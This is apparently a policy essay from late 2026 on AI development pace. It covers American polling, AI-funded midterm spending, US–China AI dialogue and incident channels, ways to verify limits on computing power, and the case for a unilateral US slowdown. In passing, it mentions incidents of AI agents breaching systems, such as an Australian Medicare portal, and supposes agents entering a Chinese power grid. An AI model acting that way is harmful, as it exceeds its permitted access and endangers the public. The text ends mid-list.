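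The Associated Press and the research centre NORC published a comparable poll in October, after the break-ins. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64% of adults said "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". That looks like no change since Pew's February poll, and it may even be a fall. Leaving out Pew's unsure respondents, 75% said too quickly in February, compared with 65% in October. The two organisations use different methods, so the comparison is rough, but there is no sign in it that the incidents increased support for slowing down.

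Democrats and Republicans may have moved apart on whether AI is advancing too quickly. In YouGov's poll of 29 May to 1 June, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said it was. In the October poll, about three-quarters of Democrats said so, but only about half of Republicans did. Trump publicly rejected a slowdown between the two polls. John Zaller argued in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) that people tend to take their views on unfamiliar issues from leaders of their own party. If that happened here, a president who dismisses a warning could also reduce his own voters' demand for restraint.

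Support for slowing down predates all of these events. In August 2023 the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation, paid YouGov to survey 1,001 American voters. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reports that 72% wanted to slow AI development and 8% wanted to speed it up. In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, surveyed 2,000 adults and found that 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Both sponsors wanted such results, but Pew and the Associated Press, which did not, found similar figures.

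Survey respondents can say that AI is moving too fast without giving anything up, and many who say so doubt that anyone can fix the problem. In Pew's research, 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI, and 59% had little or none in companies to develop it responsibly (University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI's Societal Impact*).

### When the question mentions China

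Opponents of restraint say voters would change their minds if they understood that China might win. Several pollsters have asked the public about that trade-off or a similar one.

| Poll | Who answered | Choice in the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axios Harris, May 2025 | 2,123 adults | Companies go slowly and get AI right, or advance fast despite mistakes | 77% to 23% for going slowly |
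| Fox News, 12–15 December 2025 | 1,001 registered voters | Careful development to manage risks, or rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% to 20% for care |
| Change Research, 3–7 April 2026 | 2,702 registered voters | Stricter rules, even if the United States might lose its lead to China | A majority for stricter rules |
| CBS News and YouGov, 16–18 September 2026 | 2,051 adults | Separate questions about the pace of AI and about China | Most would slow AI but not stop it, and most want to develop it faster than China |

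The Axios Harris question, described in The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) and AURN News' *Most Americans Say AI Is Advancing Too Quickly* (2025), did not mention China. Mentioning China made surprisingly little difference in Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, but people readily agree with the word "careful", and careful development need not be slow. Swartz (2026) reports a harder test in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. His firm, Change Research, told people that strict rules might cause the United States to lose its lead, and most still chose the rules. In September 2023, the AI Policy Institute tested five versions of the argument that it is "better us than China", and a majority rejected each one (Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?*).

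Other poll wordings produce answers more favourable to speeding up. In 2024, America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, found that a plurality of respondents thought Chinese leadership in AI was a greater risk to Americans than rapid development at home. Even in that poll, only a minority wanted rapid development.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) let people favor both slowing AI down and staying ahead of China. Most wanted AI to slow down, and most wanted the United States to develop it faster than China. Both can happen if China slows too, or if the American lead is large enough that the United States could lose some of it and still be ahead. A president could therefore quote the same poll to support a joint slowdown or a race.

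People also care more about controlling AI than about competing with China. About eight in ten adults in the October poll called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that 43% consider American leadership extremely or very important. Most respondents, surveyed on 22–28 June, thought China was already ahead, contrary to what Trump tells them.

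These preferences might not survive a crisis. In the early 1980s around 70% of Americans told pollsters they supported a freeze on American and Soviet nuclear weapons, but support fell sharply when the question added that the Soviet Union might cheat or end up stronger. In November 1982 voters approved a freeze in eight of the nine states that held referendums on it. Two years later Ronald Reagan, who opposed the freeze, won 49 states. He had by then softened his language about the Soviet Union, and he later negotiated arms reductions, so the freeze movement may have had some influence even though it didn't get a freeze.

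### Opinion in China and Europe

Chinese people appear much more comfortable with AI than Americans. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents said that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. However, Ipsos's online sample in China is more urban, educated and affluent than the population, and respondents may hesitate to criticise a technology that the state promotes. The question was also about products, not systems that might escape control. The survey is therefore weak evidence that Chinese people would oppose a slowdown, but it gives little reason to expect them to demand one. The Communist Party sometimes responds to public anger. It abandoned its strict COVID-19 controls in December 2022, within weeks of street protests, although the cost of the controls and the spread of the virus also put pressure on it to do so.

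European opinion looks more cautious. In a spring 2024 Eurobarometer survey for the European Commission, 84% of about 26,000 people across the EU agreed that AI at work needs careful management to protect privacy and ensure transparency. This shows support for rules on how AI is used, which the EU already has, but is little evidence of what people think about the pace of frontier research. Few of the leading laboratories are in Europe, so even strong European demand for restraint would have to work through access to the European market.

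### How many people vote on it

An October 2026 NBC News poll found that 3% of American voters considered AI data centres the country's most important issue. In a large SSRS survey of midterm voters for the Associated Press and the main broadcasters, about four in ten named the economy and three in ten the state of democracy (PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026)).

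In the same survey, AI appears more important when people rate issues one at a time. Boston 25 News' *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump's economic policies* (2026) reports that about six in ten of the more than 100,000 voters thought AI would do more to hurt society than help it. About a quarter called AI a "crucial" factor in their vote, compared with about half for high prices. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most crucial one.

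Polls that let people name only one issue probably understate concern about AI, and polls that ask people to rate each issue probably overstate it, because people can call everything important. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) notes that voters' main objection to data centres is higher electricity prices, so some who named the cost of living may have been thinking partly of AI. But people who are angry about their electricity bills don't necessarily want AI research to slow down.

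The election results do not show how much AI mattered. Democrats won both chambers, but prices were high and Trump was unpopular. Hart Research, polling for the advocacy group Climate Power, found that Democrats had a 21-point advantage on data centres among voters in battleground areas, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). Yet Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not. Reason attributes this to Republicans also turning against data centres, which left Democrats with little to distinguish them. Democrats may also have used the issue mainly in harder races.

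### What the campaign money bought

Two political networks focused on AI, both financed with money from the AI industry, spent heavily on the midterms. Public First, which Anthropic and Dario Amodei support, wants stricter rules. It says it spent more than $63 million, and 10 of the 17 congressional candidates it backed won. Leading the Future, whose donors include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light federal regulation. It spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won, with two races still undecided (NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*).

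The industry's higher success rate, 85% compared with 59%, is poor evidence that its spending helped candidates win. Many of its candidates held safe seats and had hardly any record on AI. Its Senate candidate in strongly Republican South Carolina lost despite at least $4.1 million of support. Molly White, who tracks political spending by technology companies, combines AI groups with the much larger crypto groups in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026). She counts nine defeats in the first twelve competitive races to be called, with $74.7 million spent on losing sides and $28.3 million on winning ones.

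Leading the Future put $27.38 million into primaries, where it thought advertising was more effective (UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*). Its best-known victory came in June, when it spent $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, the main author of New York's AI law, in a Democratic primary. Public First spent $15 million supporting him. The victory led OpenAI employees to object so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million.

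Bores's defeat could deter other legislators, but the November results gave them reasons to fear voters more. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's AI laws, and Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's, both won seats in Congress. Byron Donalds accepted over $2 million of advertising from Leading the Future while running for governor of Florida, then supported state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Democrats in Congress now plan subpoenas and laws to protect jobs from AI. None of these winners campaigned mainly on slowing frontier research, so the most likely result is more oversight rather than a slowdown.

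### When opinion moves policy

Political scientists have found that majority support is often not enough to get a policy adopted. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared 1,779 policy proposals from 1981 to 2002 with survey results. Proposals that 80% of the public favoured became policy only about 43% of the time. After Gilens and Page controlled for the preferences of affluent people and organised groups, the views of ordinary citizens had almost no separate effect. Critics reply that the middle class and the affluent usually want the same things, so their influence is hard to separate.

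Governments are more likely to follow public opinion on issues that get public attention. Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips's *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012) found that US state policy matched majority opinion only about half the time, but more often on prominent issues. Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) explains why. On technical matters that voters ignore, business lobbyists have the expertise and officials' attention, but they lose much of this advantage once the public takes an interest.

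These findings suggest that voters can now beat the industry on data centres, while automated AI research is still a matter for specialists. A warning of an intelligence explosion would need to make it a public issue too. The warning might do more by making existing supporters of restraint care enough to vote on the issue than by persuading new ones. Even then, 41 senators could block a federal law before it reached Trump.

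States offer an easier route, since one party often controls the whole government. Voters also seem protective of state laws. In a December 2025 poll of 2,257 likely voters for the campaign group Demand Progress, 61% of Democrats and 68% of independents said they would be less likely to support a Democrat who voted to block such laws (Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* (2025)). Demand Progress opposes blocking them, and people are poor judges of what would change their vote, but the Senate's 99–1 vote that year is consistent with the poll.

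Unions have won limits on AI and automation that legislatures did not provide. Hollywood's writers struck for 148 days in 2023 and obtained rules on how studios may use AI in scripts. American dockworkers struck for three days in October 2024 and later won contract limits on port automation. Both contracts restrict how employers use a technology but do not restrict its developers. Unions are also divided, because building data centres gives construction workers jobs.

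Religious leaders can reach conservatives who distrust both Democrats and AI companies. In May 2025 the evangelical pastors Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, both supporters of President Trump, wrote to him welcoming AI that cures disease but warning against autonomous machines smarter than people. Pope Leo XIV said the same month that he had chosen his name partly because of AI, recalling Leo XIII's defence of workers during the industrial revolution. Religious leaders' influence on policy is hard to trace, but they could matter if Republican voters are following Trump's lead in turning against a slowdown.

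### Would a ban on data centres slow AI?

Local opposition is the form of public pressure that has produced actual prohibitions. Reason counted 41 data-centre measures on local ballots in November, and opponents won all but two. In a poll, 72% of respondents opposed an AI data centre in their own community (EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026)).

IFP, a Washington think tank that promotes innovation, worries in a 2026 report that public alarm will produce poorly targeted measures, such as broad bans on new data centres. It accepts that such a ban would slow AI research, but objects that it would also block medical discoveries, wider use of existing AI and work on making AI safer. IFP would prefer officials to set thresholds in advance for which kinds of automated research are too dangerous. A laboratory that crossed one would have an incentive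 to move staff and computing power to safety work or to useful products.

People who want AI to slow down can answer that a crude limit is better than a precise one that nobody enacts. A national ban on new data centres would also make it harder for companies to move computing power to other models, as OpenAI did when it restricted only Astra.

Local bans are much weaker. By NDTV Profit's count, 43 cities have voted for restrictions, out of roughly 19,500 municipalities in the country, and a developer can build in the next county or abroad. Companies could also satisfy many opponents by paying for their own electricity, since voters' main complaint is the price of power. That would remove the political obstacle without reducing the computing power available.

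A ban might also slow the wrong activity. A company short of chips has to choose between serving customers and running research, and one that expected an intelligence explosion might well choose research. The ban may also take effect too late, because blocking a construction project affects computers that would have started work a year or more later, while a software-driven explosion could begin in data centres that are already running.

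## Slowing down together

A town that blocks a data centre may only send it abroad, and a country that limits AI development may only help its rivals. If the United States and China slowed down together, neither would have to fear that slowing down would help the other. Trump and Xi discussed AI at three summits in 2026. They agreed to keep talking, to warn each other about accidents and, by one American account, to keep people involved in military decisions. Neither leader agreed to limit the pace of AI development in his country.

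### What the two governments agreed

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year Biden and Xi affirmed that people must keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not continue after the US changed presidents, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to resume official AI talks. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, calls it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States could hold the talks because "we are in the lead", according to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026).

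After the September summit in Washington, each government published its own version of the written terms. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House wrote that the two countries had "established" a Super Intelligence Dialogue and would hold the next exchange "by November 2026". China's State Council wrote that they had agreed to establish an AI Dialogue, with the next exchange "in November 2026". Both announced a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House also claimed the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The State Council kept to "AI". Because the U.S. administration uses "super intelligence" for all AI, officials could hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" for years without discussing systems far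 beyond human ability.

The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. This is the most practical item on the agenda, but exchanging test methods does not oblige either country to hold a model back.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) quotes Trump as telling NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that "we didn't get into the definition". This is closer to a shared opinion than an agreement, and neither government appears to have put it in writing.

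The understanding on military AI also rests on one man's account, Bessent's. He said after the trip that the leaders had agreed that people should always take part in "any military decisions" AI makes, and that it should not act alone in "major military actions" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The first phrase covers much more than the second, since a drone's choice of target is a military decision but hardly a major action. No written statement after the talks included the understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on machines' recommendations unless governments define which decisions people must make.

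| Subject | American version | Chinese version |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | "Established" in September | Agreement in September to establish it |
| Incident channel | Agreed in September, still in preparation on 10 November | Agreed in September |
| Safety | Exchange of testing methods (Bessent), undefined "minimum guardrails" (Trump) | Joint prevention of misuse, with AI under human control |
| Military decisions | People always take part (Bessent) | Nothing in writing |

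### An incident channel that has yet to open

The incident channel does not seem to be working yet. On 10 November Bessent described it as something the two governments were still setting up, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). By late November neither government appeared to have announced that the channel was open or that the dialogue session due that month had taken place. They also have to settle what the channel is for. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether an "incident" means a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash, and who would staff the channel on each side.

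It could still be useful. If an American company's AI agents got into a Chinese power grid, officials in Beijing would have to decide quickly whether they were under attack, and a prompt explanation might stop them from retaliating. But Washington can pass on only what it knows, and OpenAI took about two months to notice the breach of Australia's Medicare portal and several more weeks to report it. China would also have to believe the explanation, even though a government carrying out a real attack would be just as likely to offer the same one. And Chinese officials would have to take the call, which China's defence minister declined to do when his American counterpart tried to reach him after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

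War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) classes the September agreement as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals less likely to misread each other. It points out that the agreement has no way to verify or enforce compliance and would not restrain either country's AI development. The model for such measures is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis and used to avoid miscalculation during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973. In 2016 President Barack Obama used it to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election. The hotline did not slow the arms race, and the Soviet Union went from roughly 4,000 nuclear warheads in 1963 to about 40,000 in 1986.

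### Something to count

A joint slowdown would need a limit that each side could measure in the other's country. Governments tend to agree to limits on things they can see. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of missile launchers each had, because satellites could count silos and submarines. They did not limit warheads, and both then put multiple warheads on their missiles.

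Computing power is the most obvious thing to count in AI. Biden's 2023 order, for example, made developers report training runs above 10^26 operations. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 10^15 operations a second at its peak and perhaps 40% of that in practice. At that rate, a run of 10^26 operations would be hard to hide, because it would occupy 30,000 of these chips for about 96 days and draw roughly 40 megawatts, as much as tens of thousands of homes.

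Improvements in software are the equivalent of the extra warheads. Chan and colleagues estimate that software quality currently doubles every 4.5 months. At that rate, after a year a developer could do more than six times as much with the same computation (2^(12/4.5) ≈ 6.35). To keep the limit equally strict, the two governments would have to lower it by about 84% every year.

A cap on all computing power would also slow software progress, because researchers need computers for experiments. How much it would slow progress depends on how much computing power useful experiments need, which is the dispute described earlier. If they need a lot, a cap would slow research effectively, but an intelligence explosion would also be less likely even without one. If small experiments are enough, developers could set off an explosion within the cap. The two governments would then have to limit the use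 of AI for research directly, and would need to know what each other's computers were doing as well as how many there were.

### How each side could check

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) argues that whether an AI agreement is politically possible can depend on whether states can verify it. The most detailed verification plan is *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which covers AI work that uses thousands of advanced chips. It describes six largely independent layers of verification, so a state that evaded one would still have to evade the others. One layer relies on security features inside the chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. Baker and colleagues say that many of the technologies still have to be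 built and tested against determined opponents.

The table groups the layers and adds the methods intelligence agencies already use. The times are rough judgements because no government has built such a system.

| Method | What exists | What is missing | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites, power use and trade records | Governments use them now | Any view of what the computers are doing | None |
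| Whistleblowers and interviews with staff | Some legal protection in the United States | Safety for a Chinese engineer who reports a violation | Months to set up, longer to trust |
| Devices attached to chips | Ordinary network monitors and power meters | Versions that neither side can tamper with or use for spying | Probably more than a year |
| Security features inside chips | Some chips can prove which software they are running | Resistance to a state that has the chip in its hands | Several years |

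Features inside chips would take longest because only new chips would have them. If a country's stock of computing power doubled every year and every new chip had the feature, half the stock would have it after one year, three-quarters after two and seven-eighths after three. Designing the feature would take additional time.

China may not accept monitoring features built into American chips. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over the possibility that its H20 chips had back doors, and a chip that reported to foreign inspectors would have one by design. China is also using fewer American chips. Bessent said in November that China had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200 while it tried to build its own chips. Any system that relied on chips would therefore need the cooperation of Chinese manufacturers. Attached devices look more promising because engineers from both countries could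 design them together and take samples apart.

Inspectors could check for forbidden training runs without watching every chip. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a copy of the model they are training, so that inspectors could examine a sample of chips and compare the saved copies with the developer's records. If a country had declared a million chips and secretly used 30,000 of them for a forbidden run, 3% of its chips would hold evidence. A random check of 100 chips would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.97^100) of finding at least one of them.

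Random checks can't detect chips that a country never declares. In the *AI 2040* scenario, inspectors can see 98.5% of China's computing power. If China had the equivalent of a million H100s, the other 1.5% would equal 15,000 H100s, enough to complete a run of 10^26 operations in a little over six months. Intelligence agencies and whistleblowers would have to find them.

Inspection this intrusive has a precedent. Under the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors watched the gates of a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The inspectors arrived within about seven months of the signing. AI inspectors would have a harder job, because a stolen algorithm fits on a memory stick, while a missile stage is large and has to leave the factory by road or rail.

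### Responding to a cheat

Detecting a violation matters only if the other side still has time to act. The 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme was designed around "breakout time", the time Iran would need to make enough material for a bomb if it abandoned the deal. Its limits lengthened this from two or three months to about a year, which gave other governments time to respond.

Breakout could take days under an AI agreement that left the chips running, because a company can move chips from serving customers to training or research by giving them different work. OpenAI did this in August 2026 when it restricted its Astra model. The two governments could make breakout take longer by keeping the largest clusters in places where inspectors could switch them off, or by spreading chips among sites with slow connections between them. Both measures would raise companies' expenses and reduce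 efficiency, so governments would probably accept them only if they were badly frightened.

If one country violates the agreement, the simplest response is for the other to resume development. That threat may be enough to deter violations if both would rather hold back. The other country could also cut off the violator's supply of chips and chipmaking equipment. Sabotage would be faster but might start the war that the agreement was meant to prevent.

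### Why negotiators do not expect a treaty

A treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, so 34 can always block one. In 1999 the Senate rejected a ban on all nuclear tests by 51 votes to 48, partly because opponents doubted that the United States could detect secret tests. The Senate would doubt even more that the country could detect secret AI research.

For this reason, Jeremie Harris of Gladstone AI calls a treaty "a non-starter", though he expects an "AI Chernobyl" to bring Trump and Xi together to negotiate (Shapira). He and his brother Edouard interviewed leading arms control negotiators and reported their views in *Arms control negotiators think there won’t be a U.S.-China AI treaty*. Their forecast assumes that present policies continue.

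War on the Rocks gives further reasons. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026, and the great powers show little interest in replacing it. States also hesitate to limit a technology whose military value they cannot yet judge. An AFP report in The Straits Times quotes Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, as saying that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". In a proposal published by Brookings, red lines and limits on releasing models come only after trust has been built gradually. Some Chinese scholars are no more hopeful. One quoted by the newsletter aisafetychina calls a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic and prefers joint exercises and technical exchanges on safety testing.

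This gradual approach makes sense if there is time for it. If Amodei and Christiano are right about the next year or two, the first exchange of testing methods could happen after the point when they wanted a slowdown to start.

### Agreements that need no ratification

A president can make an agreement with another country without the Senate's consent, as Trump did in September. The 1972 freeze on launchers was not a treaty either, but both houses of Congress approved it by ordinary resolution. American law requires such approval for an agreement that limits the country's "armaments" in a militarily significant way. Lawyers could dispute whether that rule covers a commercial AI model.

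These agreements are weak because a president can leave them as easily as he joins them. Obama made the Iran deal without a treaty, and Trump withdrew from it in 2018 although international inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping its main commitments. Xi would have to consider whether Trump's promise would hold after Trump leaves office in January 2029. Trump would also need legal power to make American companies comply, and his existing powers are poorly suited to this. China's government does not have this problem with its own companies, so an agreement between presidents might bind Chinese developers sooner than American ones.

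Governments have also limited weapons through reciprocal steps, without signing anything. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from abroad and from its ships, and invited Moscow to do the same. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later. Neither side inspected the other, and American officials later complained that Russia had not kept all its promises. In 1991 neither country expected to win a war with these weapons, and Gorbachev badly wanted to keep them out of the wrong hands as the Soviet Union fell apart.

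A closer comparison for AI is the informal halt to nuclear testing that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began in late 1958. It lasted until September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing with almost no notice and the United States followed within two weeks. In a similar arrangement for AI, each government might hold its developers below a stated limit for 90 days and renew the period if the other did the same. If one side broke its promise, the other would lose at most one period's progress, provided it found out before the next renewal.

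The last argument against the pessimists is that leaders can reach a deal very quickly once they want one. Negotiators concluded the Partial Test Ban Treaty in ten days in July 1963, after years of failed talks. They could work that fast partly because scientists from both sides had met in Geneva in 1958 to study which explosions each side could detect from a distance. No comparable joint study exists for AI training runs. If Trump and Xi met after a disaster tomorrow, they could promise to stop, but neither could show the other that his country had stopped.

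### How the American lead affects a deal

Bessent's claim that the United States can talk because it is ahead makes some sense. Kyle Chan also thinks that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more room to approve the talks. A lead would also give the United States a margin if China cheated on a joint slowdown. The table shows how long China would need to catch up if the United States stopped completely while China secretly carried on.

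| American lead | China advances at today's pace | At twice today's pace | At ten times today's pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 12 months | 6 months | 5 weeks |
| 3 months | 3 months | 6 weeks | 9 days |

If Washington had a 12-month lead at today's pace of AI progress, inspections twice a year would be enough. During an intelligence explosion, inspectors would have to catch a violation within weeks, even if the lead were the same. Washington could therefore accept much weaker verification now than after either country had automated its AI research.

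But a leader that feels safe may see no reason to give anything up. Bessent said in November that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and in the same interview that China was probably "many years behind" in chips. If he is right about the chips, the United States has enough of a lead to try a short reciprocal limit and test China's willingness to slow down, but he used the lead to argue for staying ahead.

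China's interest in a deal also depends on how far its AI is behind America's. A country that is far behind has the most to fear from a rival's intelligence explosion, but it also suspects that a slowdown would keep it behind. The Soviet Union rejected the American plan for atomic energy in 1946, when it had no bomb, and began talks on limiting missiles in November 1969, when it had about as many land-based ones as the United States. By then neither side thought it could get far enough ahead to win. A deal on AI might likewise become easier if Chinese models drew level, but American officials would then have more reason to race if they still believed that the first to finish would gain a decisive lead.

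The United States could most easily offer chips in exchange. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in data centres abroad, and Global Times reported that China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Brookings advises keeping export controls out of the safety dialogue so that a dispute over one does not stop the other. That is sensible while officials are only comparing testing methods, but it would be impossible in talks on a joint limit, because officials would be counting chips. Washington could allow China more chips if they stayed at inspected sites, but that offer will lose value each year as China fills its data centres with its own.

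## Slowing down alone

If talks with China fail or take too long, the United States could still limit its own companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, now thinks the country should regulate at home first, watch what China does, and seek a deal if China races ahead. His group's plan, *AI 2040*, instead starts the slowdown with a verified deal between the two countries. He partly regrets this in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The plan assumes that Americans cannot regulate AI until others do, although many Americans want strict rules whatever other countries do.

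Kokotajlo calls these ideas tentative. They rest on the surprising claim that the most effective way to slow Chinese AI is to slow American AI. Chinese companies can see which American bets pay off, such as Anthropic's heavy investment in coding agents, and make the same ones. He also assumes that Chinese spies have deeply penetrated the American laboratories. And Chinese companies train their models on the answers of American models, a practice called distillation. If American progress slowed, Chinese companies would have less to copy.

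### How much China draws on American progress

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* tests this claim. It cites the research organisation Epoch AI, which finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average, based on public release dates. The leading American laboratories have roughly 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. Based on how AI has improved with computing power in the past, that advantage alone should give them a lead of about 13 months. ChinaTalk attributes the gap between the expected and actual leads to "drafting", a cycling term for saving effort by riding behind the leader.

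Distillation is the best-documented form of drafting. ChinaTalk describes an Alibaba campaign of 151 million exchanges aimed at software engineering and other long tasks. American companies are trying to stop distillation by hiding their models' reasoning, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its defences have cut the data harvested by 90–99%. Coding, the skill that AI most needs to improve itself, is harder to protect because customers can see what the model does at each step and a competitor can check copied code by running it. Waiting also makes training cheaper, because suppliers sell the newest training data to American laboratories at a high price and offer it more widely, for much less, months later.

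The 13-month figure is an inference, because nobody has observed Chinese development without American models to learn from. Chinese companies might also get more out of each chip, as DeepSeek did. ChinaTalk doubts this would change much, because laboratories with more chips can run more experiments and find more efficiencies. The gap in resources is large. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese start-ups MiniMax and Zhipu combined, although Alibaba and ByteDance are much bigger than either. Estimates of the lag vary. A May 2026 analysis by Edwards and Emberson, which Chan and colleagues cite, puts open models only four months behind the best closed ones.

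The table shows how much difference drafting could make. The first results column assumes that China is 6.5 months behind and advances at today's pace whatever the United States does. The second assumes that China can catch up by copying but can pass the United States only through its own work, which is 13 months behind.

| American pace | China passes if it does not need American progress | China passes if it does |
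|---|---|---|
| Complete halt | After 6.5 months | After 13 months |
| Half speed | After 13 months | After 26 months |
| Three-quarters speed | After 26 months | After 52 months |

On the second assumption, the United States could run at half speed for two years and still be ahead, but its lead would shrink. At half speed, a six-month lag is only three months' worth of progress at today's pace, so a Chinese laboratory would be closer in ability even if it still released each model six months later. ChinaTalk similarly concludes that limits on computing power or automated research would reduce the American lead but probably not eliminate it. It also argues that a rule delaying only the release of models could preserve the gap, since Chinese companies would also have to wait for models to copy.

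If better security stopped all copying from American companies, an American slowdown would no longer slow China, which would be working from its own ideas. But China would then start from 13 months behind, so in this simple model it would overtake the United States on the same date as it would with copying, and the American lead would be larger until then. The estimates are least reliable if China has automated its own research, because it could then speed up without copying anyone. Slowing down alone is therefore safest before an intelligence explosion is close.

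### Spending the lead

American officials usually want to protect the US lead. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks as saying that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead" and that "every month counts". People who want to slow down would give up some of that lead to do so.

IFP estimates that the American lead is about eight months and argues that the United States could lengthen it before slowing down. American and allied factories can produce 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China's, but American developers have only about ten times as much as Chinese ones. IFP blames approved sales of chips such as Nvidia's H200, smuggling, foreign factories that may make chips for Chinese front companies, and the rental of chips in data centres abroad. Tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment could raise the advantage to well over 100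 times and add several months to the lead. By an industry estimate, stopping distillation could add about seven more months. In IFP's best case, the lead would exceed two years. The Commerce Department's November limits on remote access to chips address the rental problem, but the Trump administration still allows sales of the H200.

Stricter export controls would make it easier for the US to slow down alone, but would probably make a joint slowdown with China harder. Kokotajlo thinks existing controls have made cooperation less likely, partly because smuggling means that even the Chinese government may not know where the country's chips are. He would either enforce the controls properly or repeal them. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quotes Chinese experts who see both sides of the American debate over slowing AI as trying to contain China, and export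 controls add to that suspicion.

The value of the extra months depends on how people use them. In one small example, Anthropic postponed the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), the company moved dozens of engineers from making models more capable to safety and monitoring, with over 100 more to follow. It also dealt with more than 18,000 internal security vulnerabilities. Smaller research projects continued, so the company will make up some of the delay.

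The present lead of a few months is long enough to fix security and prepare defences against hacking. Kokotajlo thinks it is harder to get an AI that is smarter than people to share their values. He thinks this would probably take more than a year, and that people working without AI's help might not manage it in ten. If he is right, the present lead isn't long enough to make superintelligence safe, and a government that slowed down alone would eventually need either China's agreement or a much longer lead.

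### Pacing as a condition

IFP uses "pacing" more narrowly than most of the people who signed the July letter. It means that a laboratory shifts resources out of automated research only after crossing a danger threshold set in advance, an approach IFP prefers to bans on data centres. Its example triggers include an AI that finds a practical way to break widely used encryption, and one that helps design a biological weapon someone could make cheaply with ordinary equipment. Under this approach, AI could still improve much faster than it does today. IFP does not think automated research justifies such a shift yet.

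For now it recommends 23 preparatory steps. They include:

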